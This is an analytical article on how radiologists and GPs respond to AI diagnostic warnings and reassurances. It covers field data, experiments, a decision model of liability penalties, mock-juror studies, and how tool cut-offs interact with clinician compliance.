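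The radiologists may not have ignored the AI, and some might have changed their minds whenever it disagreed with them. Nobody recorded what they thought before seeing its result, and the researchers had no independent diagnosis to check their first opinions or the AI's result against. Treating the radiologist's final diagnosis as the truth would be circular, because the AI may have influenced it.

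Comparing the periods before and after the AI arrived is a little more informative. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before and 10.25% after. The difference is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. If radiologists had adopted many of the AI's warnings and few of its reassurances, the rate should have risen. But the patients also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%. Radiologists could also have changed their minds in both directions, with the effects on the rate cancelling out.

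### Why did radiologists stop rejecting the AI's warnings?

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout.

If the AI was equally accurate in both years, radiologists can't have judged all its positive results correctly in both. Suppose 17% of those results were false, as in the calculation above. Of every 100 positive results in the first year, radiologists must have rejected at least 13 that were correct. In the second year, they must have accepted at least five that were false.

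Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned how accurate the AI was, or may have come to defer to it too much. Hospitals may also have encouraged them to agree with positive results to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Two more mundane possible explanations are that more sites started using the AI after the first year and that the developer improved the interface. Radiologists became more accepting of cautious advice over time, which the overall figure of 84% does not show.

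Radiologists differed widely, and some rejected half of the AI's positive results. Part of this spread is probably noise, because the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans read a median of only seven. At its usual rate, the AI would have called fewer than one of those seven positive on average.

The field data also partly test the idea that radiologists can dismiss a false mark because they can inspect it. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image in an alert. If inspection helps radiologists spot false alarms, those who inspected most should have rejected most. The quarter who inspected most often, 45% of the time, rejected 19% of positive results, and so did the quarter who inspected only 8% of alerts. Those who inspected about 26% rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most frequent inspectors found faults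 in the AI's evidence, while those who inspected 8% ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm either.

Follow-up scans could in principle show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Among 35,896 patients whose first scan came with an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When only the radiologist had found a clot at first, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. When only the AI had found one, both found no clot on 65% of the follow-up scans and a clot on 31%.

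The published percentages correspond to just 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second. The 31% is eight of those 26, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. More than 90% of patients had no second scan. Doctors presumably ordered one when they were still worried, so the patients who had one are not typical.

A follow-up scan is also an unreliable check on the first, because a clot can dissolve with treatment and a new one can form. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. The radiologists who found clots that the AI had missed may therefore have been right more often than the 54% figure suggests.

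### Doctors who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that experts can undervalue an AI's advice. Their AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists in the experiment, yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Seeing the patients' clinical histories did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

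The weight of 0.29 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for the AI's predictions would sharply reduce switching in both directions. For a radiologist with the average threshold of 25%, a warning that warrants multiplying the odds of disease by 10 should reverse a decision not to act if the radiologist's own estimate is above 3%. With a weight of 0.29, it does so only if the estimate is above about 15%. A reassurance that warrants dividing the odds by 10 should reverse a decision to act if the estimate is below 77%, but with the same weight it does so only if the estimate is below about 39%.

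This example gives warnings and reassurances the same weight because Agarwal and colleagues did not estimate separate weights for them. Even so, their results are evidence against the idea that radiologists generally follow AI too readily.

Huang and colleagues randomly chose whether each test result shown to Danish GPs was positive or negative, so the effects of the two could be separated. The GPs changed their estimates of the risk of urinary infection by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but only about 11 points after an AI result (41% less), although both tests had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%.

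Most of this difference came from GPs who ignored the AI altogether. About 34% of those who saw AI results moved their estimates by less than three points in most of the cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. If these GPs did not move their estimates at all, the others must have moved theirs by about 16 points after an AI result and 20 after a dipstick result. The AI's disadvantage among GPs who used the information was therefore less than half the overall difference.

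Before the experiment, the GPs rated the dipstick's accuracy slightly below the figures the researchers then showed them. GPs who ignored the AI were more likely to write that they were sceptical of it or could not see how it worked, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra patient data it drew on. None of them mentioned legal liability. GPs who used the AI tended to work in clinics with more video and email consultations, but their prescribing records were similar to those of the GPs who ignored it.

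A GP who thinks there is a 50% chance of infection should raise that to 67% after a positive result from the AI tool and lower it to 25% after a negative one. A GP who treats the two results as equally informative, as these GPs did, would lower it only to 33% after a negative result. With a treatment threshold of 30%, that GP would still prescribe antibiotics when the correct decision is not to. The GPs discounted the AI's negative results most, so discounting its advice led to more treatment.

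Doctors discount warnings as well. *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*, a Croatian news report from tportal, describes a study by Google, the NHS and Imperial College London that used about 115,000 mammograms from five British screening centres. When a radiologist and the AI disagreed, other specialists reviewed the mammogram. In 93 cases, these reviewers overruled the AI when it had correctly detected cancer, often because they were unsure how it had reached its conclusion.

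Judging whether the reviewers were too sceptical requires knowing how many correct warnings they accepted and how many false ones they rejected. Cancer is so rare in screening that most warnings a radiologist disputes are likely to be false. Reviewers who sensibly rejected most of them would still overrule the AI on some real cancers.

### What might explain the conflict

The studies in this section differ in what the clinicians had to do, what the researchers measured and how each tool turned its findings into advice:

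| Study | Task | Measure | Tool's cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Search mammograms for cancer | Accuracy when the tool was wrong | Marked regions scoring at least 10 out of 100 | Missing marks misled readers, but false marks did not |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Search lung scans for clots | Agreement with the final diagnosis | Flagged 10.7% of scans | Agreement with 97% of negative and 84% of positive results |
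| Agarwal and colleagues | Estimate the probability of chest conditions | Change in estimated probability | None, as the AI gave a probability | Too little weight on the AI, with no separate figures by direction |
| Huang and colleagues | Judge written cases of urinary infection | Change in estimated probability and prescribing | Sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60% | Negative results discounted more than positive ones |

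The task may be the most important difference. In a written case, the doctor has read every relevant fact before the advice appears, so the advice can change how the doctor weighs those facts but can't cause the doctor to overlook one. The GPs in the bowel cancer study and the physicians in Ryan and colleagues' survey, who followed cautious advice more readily, both judged written cases. A mammogram reader has to find the tumour first, and reassurance can do harm by leading the reader to stop searching too early.

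This can't be the whole explanation, because false marks do mislead some people in search tasks. In the study of brain aneurysms, they misled inexperienced readers but not the most experienced ones. The mammogram readers in Chen's study were experienced too. Recognising a false mark may take expertise, while expertise may give less protection against a missing one. If so, novices would be misled by both kinds of error, and experts mainly by missing marks. Showing novices and experts the same false and missing marks would test this.

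The form of the reassurance probably also matters. Huang and colleagues' GPs saw an explicit negative result and could decide how far to believe it. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave a probability for each condition, so participants could likewise accept or dispute a low figure. Someone reading a mammogram may not realise that the absence of a mark on a region is advice they could dispute.

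Finally, the tools' warnings differed in strength. On the assumptions used earlier, a positive result from the lung-clot AI multiplied the odds of disease by about 43, while one from the urinary infection tool only doubled them. A radiologist who rejected half of the lung-clot warnings would probably be missing clots, but a GP might be right to withhold antibiotics after half of the urinary warnings.

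## Why people may give cautious advice extra weight

A warning can lead a doctor to treat a patient even when the doctor still believes the patient is better off without treatment. Suppose a doctor thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so treats patients whose risk of illness is above 10%. After taking a tool's warning into account, the doctor puts one patient's risk at 7%, which is too low to justify treatment. But if the patient turns out to be ill, anyone who reviews the records will see that the doctor went against a warning, so the doctor treats the patient anyway.

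If a doctor ignores an automated warning and misses a disease, the miss is worse for the doctor than it would have been without the warning, although it does the patient no more harm. The doctor could face a lawsuit, lose the patient's confidence or feel regret. Reassuring advice can have a similar effect, because a doctor who ignores it and raises a false alarm may also have to answer for that. These added consequences therefore explain a preference for cautious advice only if they are greater for ignoring a warning than for ignoring reassurance.

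### A model of advice that is costly to defy

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this idea mathematically. A designer chooses when an algorithm recommends the cautious option and when it recommends the other. A decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge, combines the recommendation with private information that the algorithm lacks, then decides. The designer and the decision-maker agree on how much harm each type of error does, and the decision-maker knows how reliable the advice is. Their interests differ only because the decision-maker suffers an extra personal penalty for errors made against the advice.

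In the main version of the model, defying the advice costs nothing if the decision turns out well. Let D_FN be the extra cost of a miss made against cautious advice, and D_FP the extra cost of a false alarm raised against reassuring advice. After cautious advice, the doctor acts when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + D_FN)

and after reassuring advice, when

p > (C_FP + D_FP) / (C_FP + C_FN + D_FP).

Here p is the doctor's estimate after allowing for the information in the advice. Without the extra costs, both expressions reduce to the ordinary treatment threshold.

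With a cost ratio of 9, an extra penalty of 9 for a miss lowers the threshold after a warning from 10% to 1/19, or 5.3%, so the doctor treats the patient with a 7% risk. Treating does that patient more expected harm (0.93 units) than not treating (0.63 units). But the doctor loses 18 units from a miss after a warning, so the doctor's expected loss is 1.26 units from not treating and 0.93 from treating.

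An extra penalty of 1 for a false alarm raises the doctor's threshold for treating a patient after a reassurance from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. The doctor will then send home a patient whose risk is still 15%, although treatment would do less expected harm (0.85 units instead of 1.35).

### When the penalties favour caution

On the odds scale, the penalty of 9 for a miss and the penalty of 1 for a false alarm shift the doctor's threshold by the same factor, in opposite directions. The ordinary threshold is 1/9. The penalty for a miss halves it to 1/18, and the penalty for a false alarm doubles it to 2/9. A doctor who faces both penalties will follow warnings and reassurances too readily, with no bias towards either.

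What matters is the size of each penalty relative to the harm of the error itself. The doctor favours caution only if D_FN / C_FN is greater than D_FP / C_FP. For a cost ratio of 9, different penalties have these effects:

| Extra cost of a miss against a warning | Extra cost of a false alarm against a reassurance | Threshold after a warning | Threshold after a reassurance | Advice with the stronger pull |
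|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 5.3% | 10% | Warning |
| 9 | 1 | 5.3% | 18% | Neither |
| 9 | 4 | 5.3% | 36% | Reassurance |
| 1 | 1 | 9.1% | 18% | Reassurance |

The last row shows that if a hospital blamed doctors equally for either error, doctors would give more extra weight to reassurance than to warnings. A miss is already so bad for the doctor that one more unit of blame hardly changes the threshold.

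Equal pulls can also change different numbers of decisions. For the clinician in the earlier example whose estimates range evenly from 0% to 100%, penalties of 9 and 1 would raise the switch rate more for reassurances (from 33% to about 55%) than for warnings (from 76% to about 88%).

McLaughlin and Spiess offer two reasons for the penalties, one of which is institutional. An insurer may penalize a doctor who orders an unnecessary test, but a lawsuit is unlikely, whereas a doctor who harms a patient after ignoring a warning may have to defend the decision. This would make D_FN large and D_FP small.

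Their other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A doctor might compare each outcome with the result of following the advice, and count any shortfall as a loss. If losses feel twice as bad as equal gains, the penalties are exactly 9 and 1. McLaughlin and Spiess focus on misses because they carry the larger penalty. But on the odds scale, loss aversion strengthens both kinds of advice equally, so it can explain why doctors follow a tool too much but not why they would favour its warnings.

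A third possibility is to extend the model so that overriding advice has a fixed cost, whether or not the decision turns out to be wrong. Suppose a system makes doctors type a reason for each override, and they find this half as bad as a false alarm. With a cost ratio of 9, the threshold becomes 5% after a warning and 15% after a reassurance. The warning has the larger effect this time, because it divides the threshold odds by 2.1, while the reassurance multiplies them by only 1.6. If overriding were as bad as a false alarm, doctors would obey every warning, even one they were certain was wrong. A tedious override form could therefore make doctors prefer cautious advice even if they had no fear of being sued.

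### What the penalties do to decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow advice more, and that this extra compliance never reduces expected harm and usually increases it, because the doctor stops acting on information the tool lacks. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. These results assume that the doctor and the designer agree on how harmful each error is. If a doctor had worried too little about misses, a penalty for ignoring warnings could improve their decisions.

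The model also implies that if the penalty for defying one recommendation rises, designers should have the algorithm issue that recommendation less often. Fewer patients are then exposed to the distorted decision, and each remaining recommendation is stronger evidence. The proof assumes that the doctor's and the algorithm's private information are independent given the information they share, that a higher score from either always means a higher risk, and that the penalties are small. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that the rule can fail outside such conditions.

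The adjustment may be slight. In their simplest example, the doctor and the tool each have a score between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the patient is ill if the scores add up to 1 or more. Without penalties, the tool should issue a warning for half of the patients. With a cost ratio of 9 and a penalty of 9 for ignoring a warning, the share is 49.4%. Even with an unlimited penalty, it would fall only to 47.4%, and the tool would still cut the expected harm by almost half compared with the doctor alone.

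McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a neutral output for borderline cases, which leaves the doctor with no advice to go against. They model what would happen if the penalties existed, but they did not measure any.

### What mock jurors punish

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues looked for a legal penalty in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case against a radiologist. In one version, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

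Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when an AI system had flagged an abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case involving a bleed and 78.7% in a case involving cancer. Both rates were higher than when the AI, like the radiologist, had found nothing. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had been told how often the AI was wrong.

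This supports the idea that missing a disease is worse for a radiologist after a warning than after a reassurance. It doesn't show that going against a warning is worse than going against a reassurance, because every radiologist in these cases had missed something. The opposite case would be a radiologist who reports a bleed that the AI has correctly ruled out, and whose patient is then harmed by unnecessary treatment.

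The lower rate when the AI agreed with the radiologist could even make reassurance more attractive. Suppose an AI's agreement halved the doctor's cost of a miss, from 9 units to 4.5. The threshold after a reassurance would rise to 18%, the same as if the doctor faced an extra penalty of 1 unit for a false alarm. Finding out whether the verdicts make doctors more or less cautious overall requires comparing them with verdicts on a radiologist who had no AI. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI correctly found "could be worse" than missing it with no AI, which suggests that at least part of the gap is a penalty for ignoring the warning.

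*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports his team's next experiment. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

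Jurors sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) when the radiologist read the images once and in 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read them twice, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). The added legal risk of ignoring a warning therefore depends on how carefully the radiologist appears to have worked. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for the second reading or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's, but the study design cannot separate these explanations.

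Here too, the radiologist always rejected a correct warning. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. Less blame also doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, reading the images first did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice.

### Do jurors treat the two kinds of defiance differently?

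An older experiment on treatment did vary the direction of the advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a physician whose patient had been harmed by chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected its recommendation. The 1,356 participants in the analysis rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale. Sorted by the dose the patient received, the average ratings were:

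| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |

Participants rated the physician lower for rejecting the AI's advice, and by the same amount whichever dose the AI had recommended. They also preferred the standard dose by 0.68 points, regardless of which dose the AI had recommended.

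Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Among 1,202 American adults, the penalty for going against the AI's advice was smaller, at 0.42 points, but again the same for both doses. They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians marked a colleague down by 0.24 points for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice and by 0.76 points for giving the nonstandard dose against it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

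These results suggest that people disapprove of going against an AI's advice in general. They are only indirect evidence about diagnosis, since neither dose is clearly the cautious one. A high dose guards against the cancer and a low dose against the drug's side effects. The patient was also harmed in every scenario, whereas most false alarms in diagnosis do too little harm to lead to a lawsuit.

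That difference in harm may matter more than jurors' attitudes. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review which found that most negligence claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of American radiology claims, compared with 27.6% of claims in other specialties, though that figure does not separate misses from false alarms.

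Radiologists faced legal claims for missed tumours before they had AI. If they fear such claims, they will use a lower threshold for suspecting cancer in every patient, including those whom the tool has cleared. This fear gives cautious advice extra weight only if missing a tumour after ignoring the tool's warning is more likely to lead to a claim, or harder to defend, than missing the same tumour without a warning.

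Courts have hardly begun to settle that question. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents. Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, and adds that a clinician could be liable for accepting a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

Fear of blame may influence how doctors respond to automated advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI system, such as one that flags patients at risk of suicide. One thought that a psychiatrist who trusted the system would still be at fault if the patient died. If doctors expect blame for a death whether they follow the system or disagree with it, they have a reason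 to be cautious with every patient but no special reason to follow the system's warnings.

### Patients mind less if the doctor is the cautious one

Doctors may also worry about losing a patient's confidence. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a screening scan had found a nodule in their lung. The low-risk reading put the chance of cancer at 1% to 2%, with advice to repeat the scan in six months. The medium-risk reading put it at 5% to 15%, with advice to have a more detailed scan immediately.

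Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation from 1 to 6, rated the radiologist as a provider from 1 to 10, and chose which scan they would have:

| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Agreement with radiologist | Rating of radiologist | Chose immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 4.57 | 7.45 | 37% |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 7.55 | 37% |
| Wait | Scan now | 4.01 | 6.82 | 52% |
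| Scan now | Wait | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% |

Radiologists received lower ratings when they recommended less testing than the AI, but not when they recommended more. This pattern would give cautious advice extra weight, and it appeared even though nobody in the scenario had yet been harmed.

The experiment shows a penalty for defying an AI's warning but can't rule out one for defying its reassurance. A radiologist who advised waiting against the AI's advice can be compared with one who advised waiting without any AI, but there was no such comparison for a radiologist who advised an immediate scan. Participants might have rated their agreement with that radiologist at 5 out of 6 if there had been no AI, in which case defying its reassurance would have lowered the rating by 0.37 points.

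Some of the lower agreement may also come from what people learned about their risk rather than from blaming the radiologist. Someone who hears that an AI puts their risk at 5% to 15% has a reason to want the immediate scan, even if they think no less of the radiologist. The 0.63-point fall in the radiologist's rating is better evidence that the radiologist is personally blamed.

Reactions also depended on how much medical care people wanted. About 40% of participants were "maximizers", who generally want doctors to do everything possible, and 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to do only what is necessary. Compared with people in between, maximizers agreed less with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI, and minimizers agreed less with one who recommended more. But minimizers did not agree significantly more with a radiologist who recommended less. At least in a population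 like this one, a doctor who wants to keep patients happy therefore has more to gain from agreeing with an AI's warning.

### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

If fear of blame makes doctors follow advice, they should follow it less when no record of it will be kept. Members of Bernstein's team tested this between 2020 and 2022, before their jury experiments. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They first read the images without AI and later with results they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had invented these results and made 12 of them wrong. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted.

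One of the six radiologists saw through the cover story, which left five for the analysis. On the X-rays with wrong results, their error rates were:

| | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrongly said "normal" (4 X-rays): missed cancers | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| AI wrongly said "abnormal" (8 X-rays): false alarms | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Keeping the result made the radiologists follow false reassurances 6.3 percentage points more often and false warnings 5.5 points more often. Only the increase for warnings was statistically significant (p = 0.03, compared with 0.13 for reassurances). But twice as many X-rays had false warnings as false reassurances, so the difference in significance is not evidence that accountability makes radiologists favour cautious advice.

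The wrong advice still had most of its effect when the radiologists expected the advice to be deleted. The record accounted for about a fifth of the total increase in missed cancers and a sixth of the increase in false alarms. The experiment carried no real legal risk, so it may understate the effect of a permanent record. But part of the remaining increase may reflect the order of the sessions, because the session without AI always came first.

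The distinction also arises in practice. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. It also cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### Regret and the reluctance to cause harm

A doctor may dread ignoring a warning even if nobody would ever find out. Anticipated regret, the expectation of feeling bad about a decision if it turns out to be wrong, can act as a penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Sending home a patient who then dies is painful, and having ignored a warning about that patient may make it worse. A patient whose referral finds nothing wrong is usually relieved, so the doctor may never think of the referral as a mistake.

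Regret would then favour cautious advice, and this effect should persist when the AI's result is deleted. The deleted results' influence on Bernstein's radiologists fits this account, but it fits equally well with the radiologists simply believing the results. Regret could also discourage the cautious step when that step is risky. A doctor who prescribes an anticoagulant against a tool's advice may regret it just as deeply if the patient then has a fatal bleed.

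Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. A doctor with this bias might give the side effects of a needless drug twice the weight they deserve. With a cost ratio of 9, that doctor's threshold for treatment would rise from 10% to 18%, whatever the tool advised. Omission bias can therefore make doctors resist cautious advice when it recommends treatment. It should have less effect on referrals, where any harm comes later and from someone else's procedure.

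The two feelings can also offset each other. If a doctor gave double weight to a miss after a warning and double weight to harm from treatment, the threshold after a warning would be 2/20, or 10%, the same as for a doctor with neither tendency. Researchers could separate the two by comparing warnings that recommend a drug with warnings that advise against one. Regret about ignoring a warning should make doctors more likely to follow both kinds, whereas omission bias should make them less likely to follow advice to prescribe and more likely to follow advice not to.

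### Protecting the doctor or caring for the patient

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid blame. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned that radiologists would order more follow-up scans for this reason, raising costs and making patients anxious. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports that his colleague Grayson Baird had a similar worry about pressure not to disagree with AI, and it lists unnecessary biopsies as another likely consequence.

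A defensive decision can look exactly like a considerate one. A patient who thinks a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm has a treatment threshold of 5.3%, the same as a doctor who fears blame for ignoring a warning and whose patient thinks a miss only nine times as bad. Comparing the doctor's threshold with and without advice helps to separate them:

| Reason for caution | No advice | After a warning | After a reassurance |
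|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has a cost ratio of 18 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Patient's ratio is 9, but doctor fears blame for ignoring warnings | 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Patient's ratio is 9, but doctor fears blame for any miss | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

If a doctor's threshold falls only after a warning, this suggests that the advice has created a cost. If the threshold is equally low in every situation, the doctor's decisions alone can't show whether the caution serves the patient or the doctor, so one has to ask the patient.

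Changes in liability law could provide a test if researchers recorded doctors' risk estimates and decisions before and after. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect would depend on the wording. If a law protected only doctors who followed an AI's wrong advice, the legal risk of rejecting advice would stay the same, and doctors would have another reason to follow it.

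## Tuning a tool to the way people respond

Developers usually choose a tool's cut-off by counting the tool's own errors. If clinicians follow warnings more readily than reassurances, the tool with the better test results can lead to worse decisions.

### Two tools in the hands of one clinician

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have the disease. Without a tool, a clinician with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would miss 10 of the 50 and raise 95 false alarms among the other 950. Tool A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and tool B has 85% and 92%.

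Suppose the clinician switches to treatment after 65% of the tool's warnings when they had first decided against it, and switches away from treatment after 20% of its reassurances when they had first decided to treat. These rates are close to those in Ryan and colleagues' survey, although some of the physicians surveyed may have been undecided at first. Suppose also that the clinician and the tool err independently.

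| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sick patients the clinician would miss** | 10 | 10 |
| Tool flags | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Clinician switches to treatment (65%) | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| **Sick patients the clinician would treat** | 40 | 40 |
| Tool clears | 2 | 6 |
| Clinician switches to no treatment (20%) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Healthy patients the clinician would leave alone** | 855 | 855 |
| Tool flags | 171 | 68.4 |
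| Clinician switches to treatment (65%) | 111.2 | 44.5 |
| **Healthy patients the clinician would treat** | 95 | 95 |
| Tool clears | 76 | 87.4 |
| Clinician switches to no treatment (20%) | 15.2 | 17.5 |

With tool A, the clinician ends up with 10 − 6.2 + 0.4 = 4.2 misses and 95 + 111.2 − 15.2 = 191 false alarms. With tool B, there are 10 − 5.5 + 1.2 = 5.7 misses and 95 + 44.5 − 17.5 = 122 false alarms. Multiplying the misses by the cost ratio and adding the false alarms gives the total harm, in units of one false alarm:

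| Cost ratio | Clinician alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 185 | 229 | 173 |
| 20 | 295 | 275 | 235 |
| 50 | 595 | 402 | 406 |

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, tool A is worse than no tool. It prevents 1.45 more misses than tool B but causes 69 more false alarms, so it is better than tool B only if a miss is more than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm.

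Testing the tools without the clinician would give a different answer. Tool A alone makes 2.5 misses and 190 false alarms, and tool B alone makes 7.5 and 76, so A becomes the better choice when the ratio exceeds about 23. If the true ratio is between 23 and 48, a developer who tests only the tools will wrongly choose A.

Advice that contradicts a person's own judgement also takes time to consider. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adds a burden for this to the harm of wrong decisions, proportional to how often the contradictions occur. Tool A contradicts the clinician in about 259 of the 1,000 cases and tool B in 170. At a cost ratio of 9, even tool B is not worth having if the burden of considering each contradiction exceeds about 7% of the harm of a false alarm.

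### Counting caution twice

If tools A and B are the same software with different cut-offs, a score between the cut-offs occurs in 10% of sick patients and 12% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.83. Such a score is slight evidence against disease, but it still produces a warning from A, which has the lower cut-off.

That warning could be correct if the tool made decisions by itself. The average patient has a 5% risk, and a score between the cut-offs lowers it only to about 4.2%, which is still above the treatment threshold if the cost ratio is more than 23. The low cut-off therefore already accounts for the greater harm of a miss. A clinician who follows the warning more readily because a miss would be so bad counts that harm twice.

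The clinician in the example would leave 865 patients untreated. About 104 of them have a score between the cut-offs, and only one of those has the disease. By accepting 65% of these weak warnings, the clinician treats about 103 healthy patients for each extra sick patient found.

Tool A would be very useful to a clinician who responded to it differently. At a cost ratio of 9, when A's warning contradicts the clinician's "no", the patient's risk is 5.3%, below the 10% threshold, so the clinician should ignore the warning. When A's reassurance contradicts "treat", the risk is 2.6%, so the clinician should follow it. Doing both would cut the total harm to 127 units, compared with 144 for the best use of tool B. The clinician in the example does nearly the opposite, accepting most of A's weak warnings and few of its strong reassurances.

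Clinicians might learn from experience to accept fewer of A's warnings, since about 19 of every 20 that contradict their judgement are false. But they would have to accept fewer than about 14% of those warnings before A did less harm than having no tool. If their responses are hard to change, raising the cut-off is the more practical remedy. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly find that designers should issue a recommendation less often when defying it becomes more costly.

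### Moving the cut-off

Developers don't often seem to choose cut-offs by this kind of calculation. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compared nine studies of tools' sensitivity and specificity. Three of the studies matched the tool's specificity to a human reader's, four used a cut-off from the vendor or built into the model, and two maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

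Maximising the Youden index implicitly weights misses more heavily than false alarms when disease is rare, even though the index looks neutral. The weight equals the number of healthy patients for each sick one, so if six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a miss counts as about 166 times as bad as a false alarm. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* gets closer to clinical practice by weighing sensitivity against the share of patients who would trigger an alert, separately for inpatients and outpatients. This accounts for workload but not for how radiologists respond to the alerts.

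Lowering a cut-off can catch more cancers. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a tool found 88.7% of 318 cancers at the developer's recommended cut-off of 10. At a cut-off of 4.5, which matched its specificity to that of human readers, it found 92.1%, or 11 more cancers. The mammography researchers who urged developers to minimise missed cancers would presumably favour the lower setting. Whether that setting would help depends on how many of the additional false marks readers accept.

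Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, tested a detection tool at two cut-off settings with six radiologists. The radiologists read 375 chest X-rays without the tool and then with it at one setting, and repeated the process a month later with the other. They did not know which setting was in use. For lung opacities, such as nodules, the tool alone had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 39% at the cautious setting, compared with 93% and 55% at the stricter one.

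| Radiologists' readings | Cautious setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without tool | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Sensitivity with tool | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Specificity without tool | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Specificity with tool | 52.3% | 57.3% |

When radiologists used the tool, their specificity was five points higher at the stricter setting than at the cautious one, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly. Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the choice of setting affects radiologists' performance. But most of the gap in specificity existed before the radiologists saw the tool's output. Across all six readers, the tool added 27 correct detections at each setting, and it added 36 false alarms at the cautious setting and 25 at the stricter one. The stricter setting therefore added 11 fewer false alarms in 1,416 readings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

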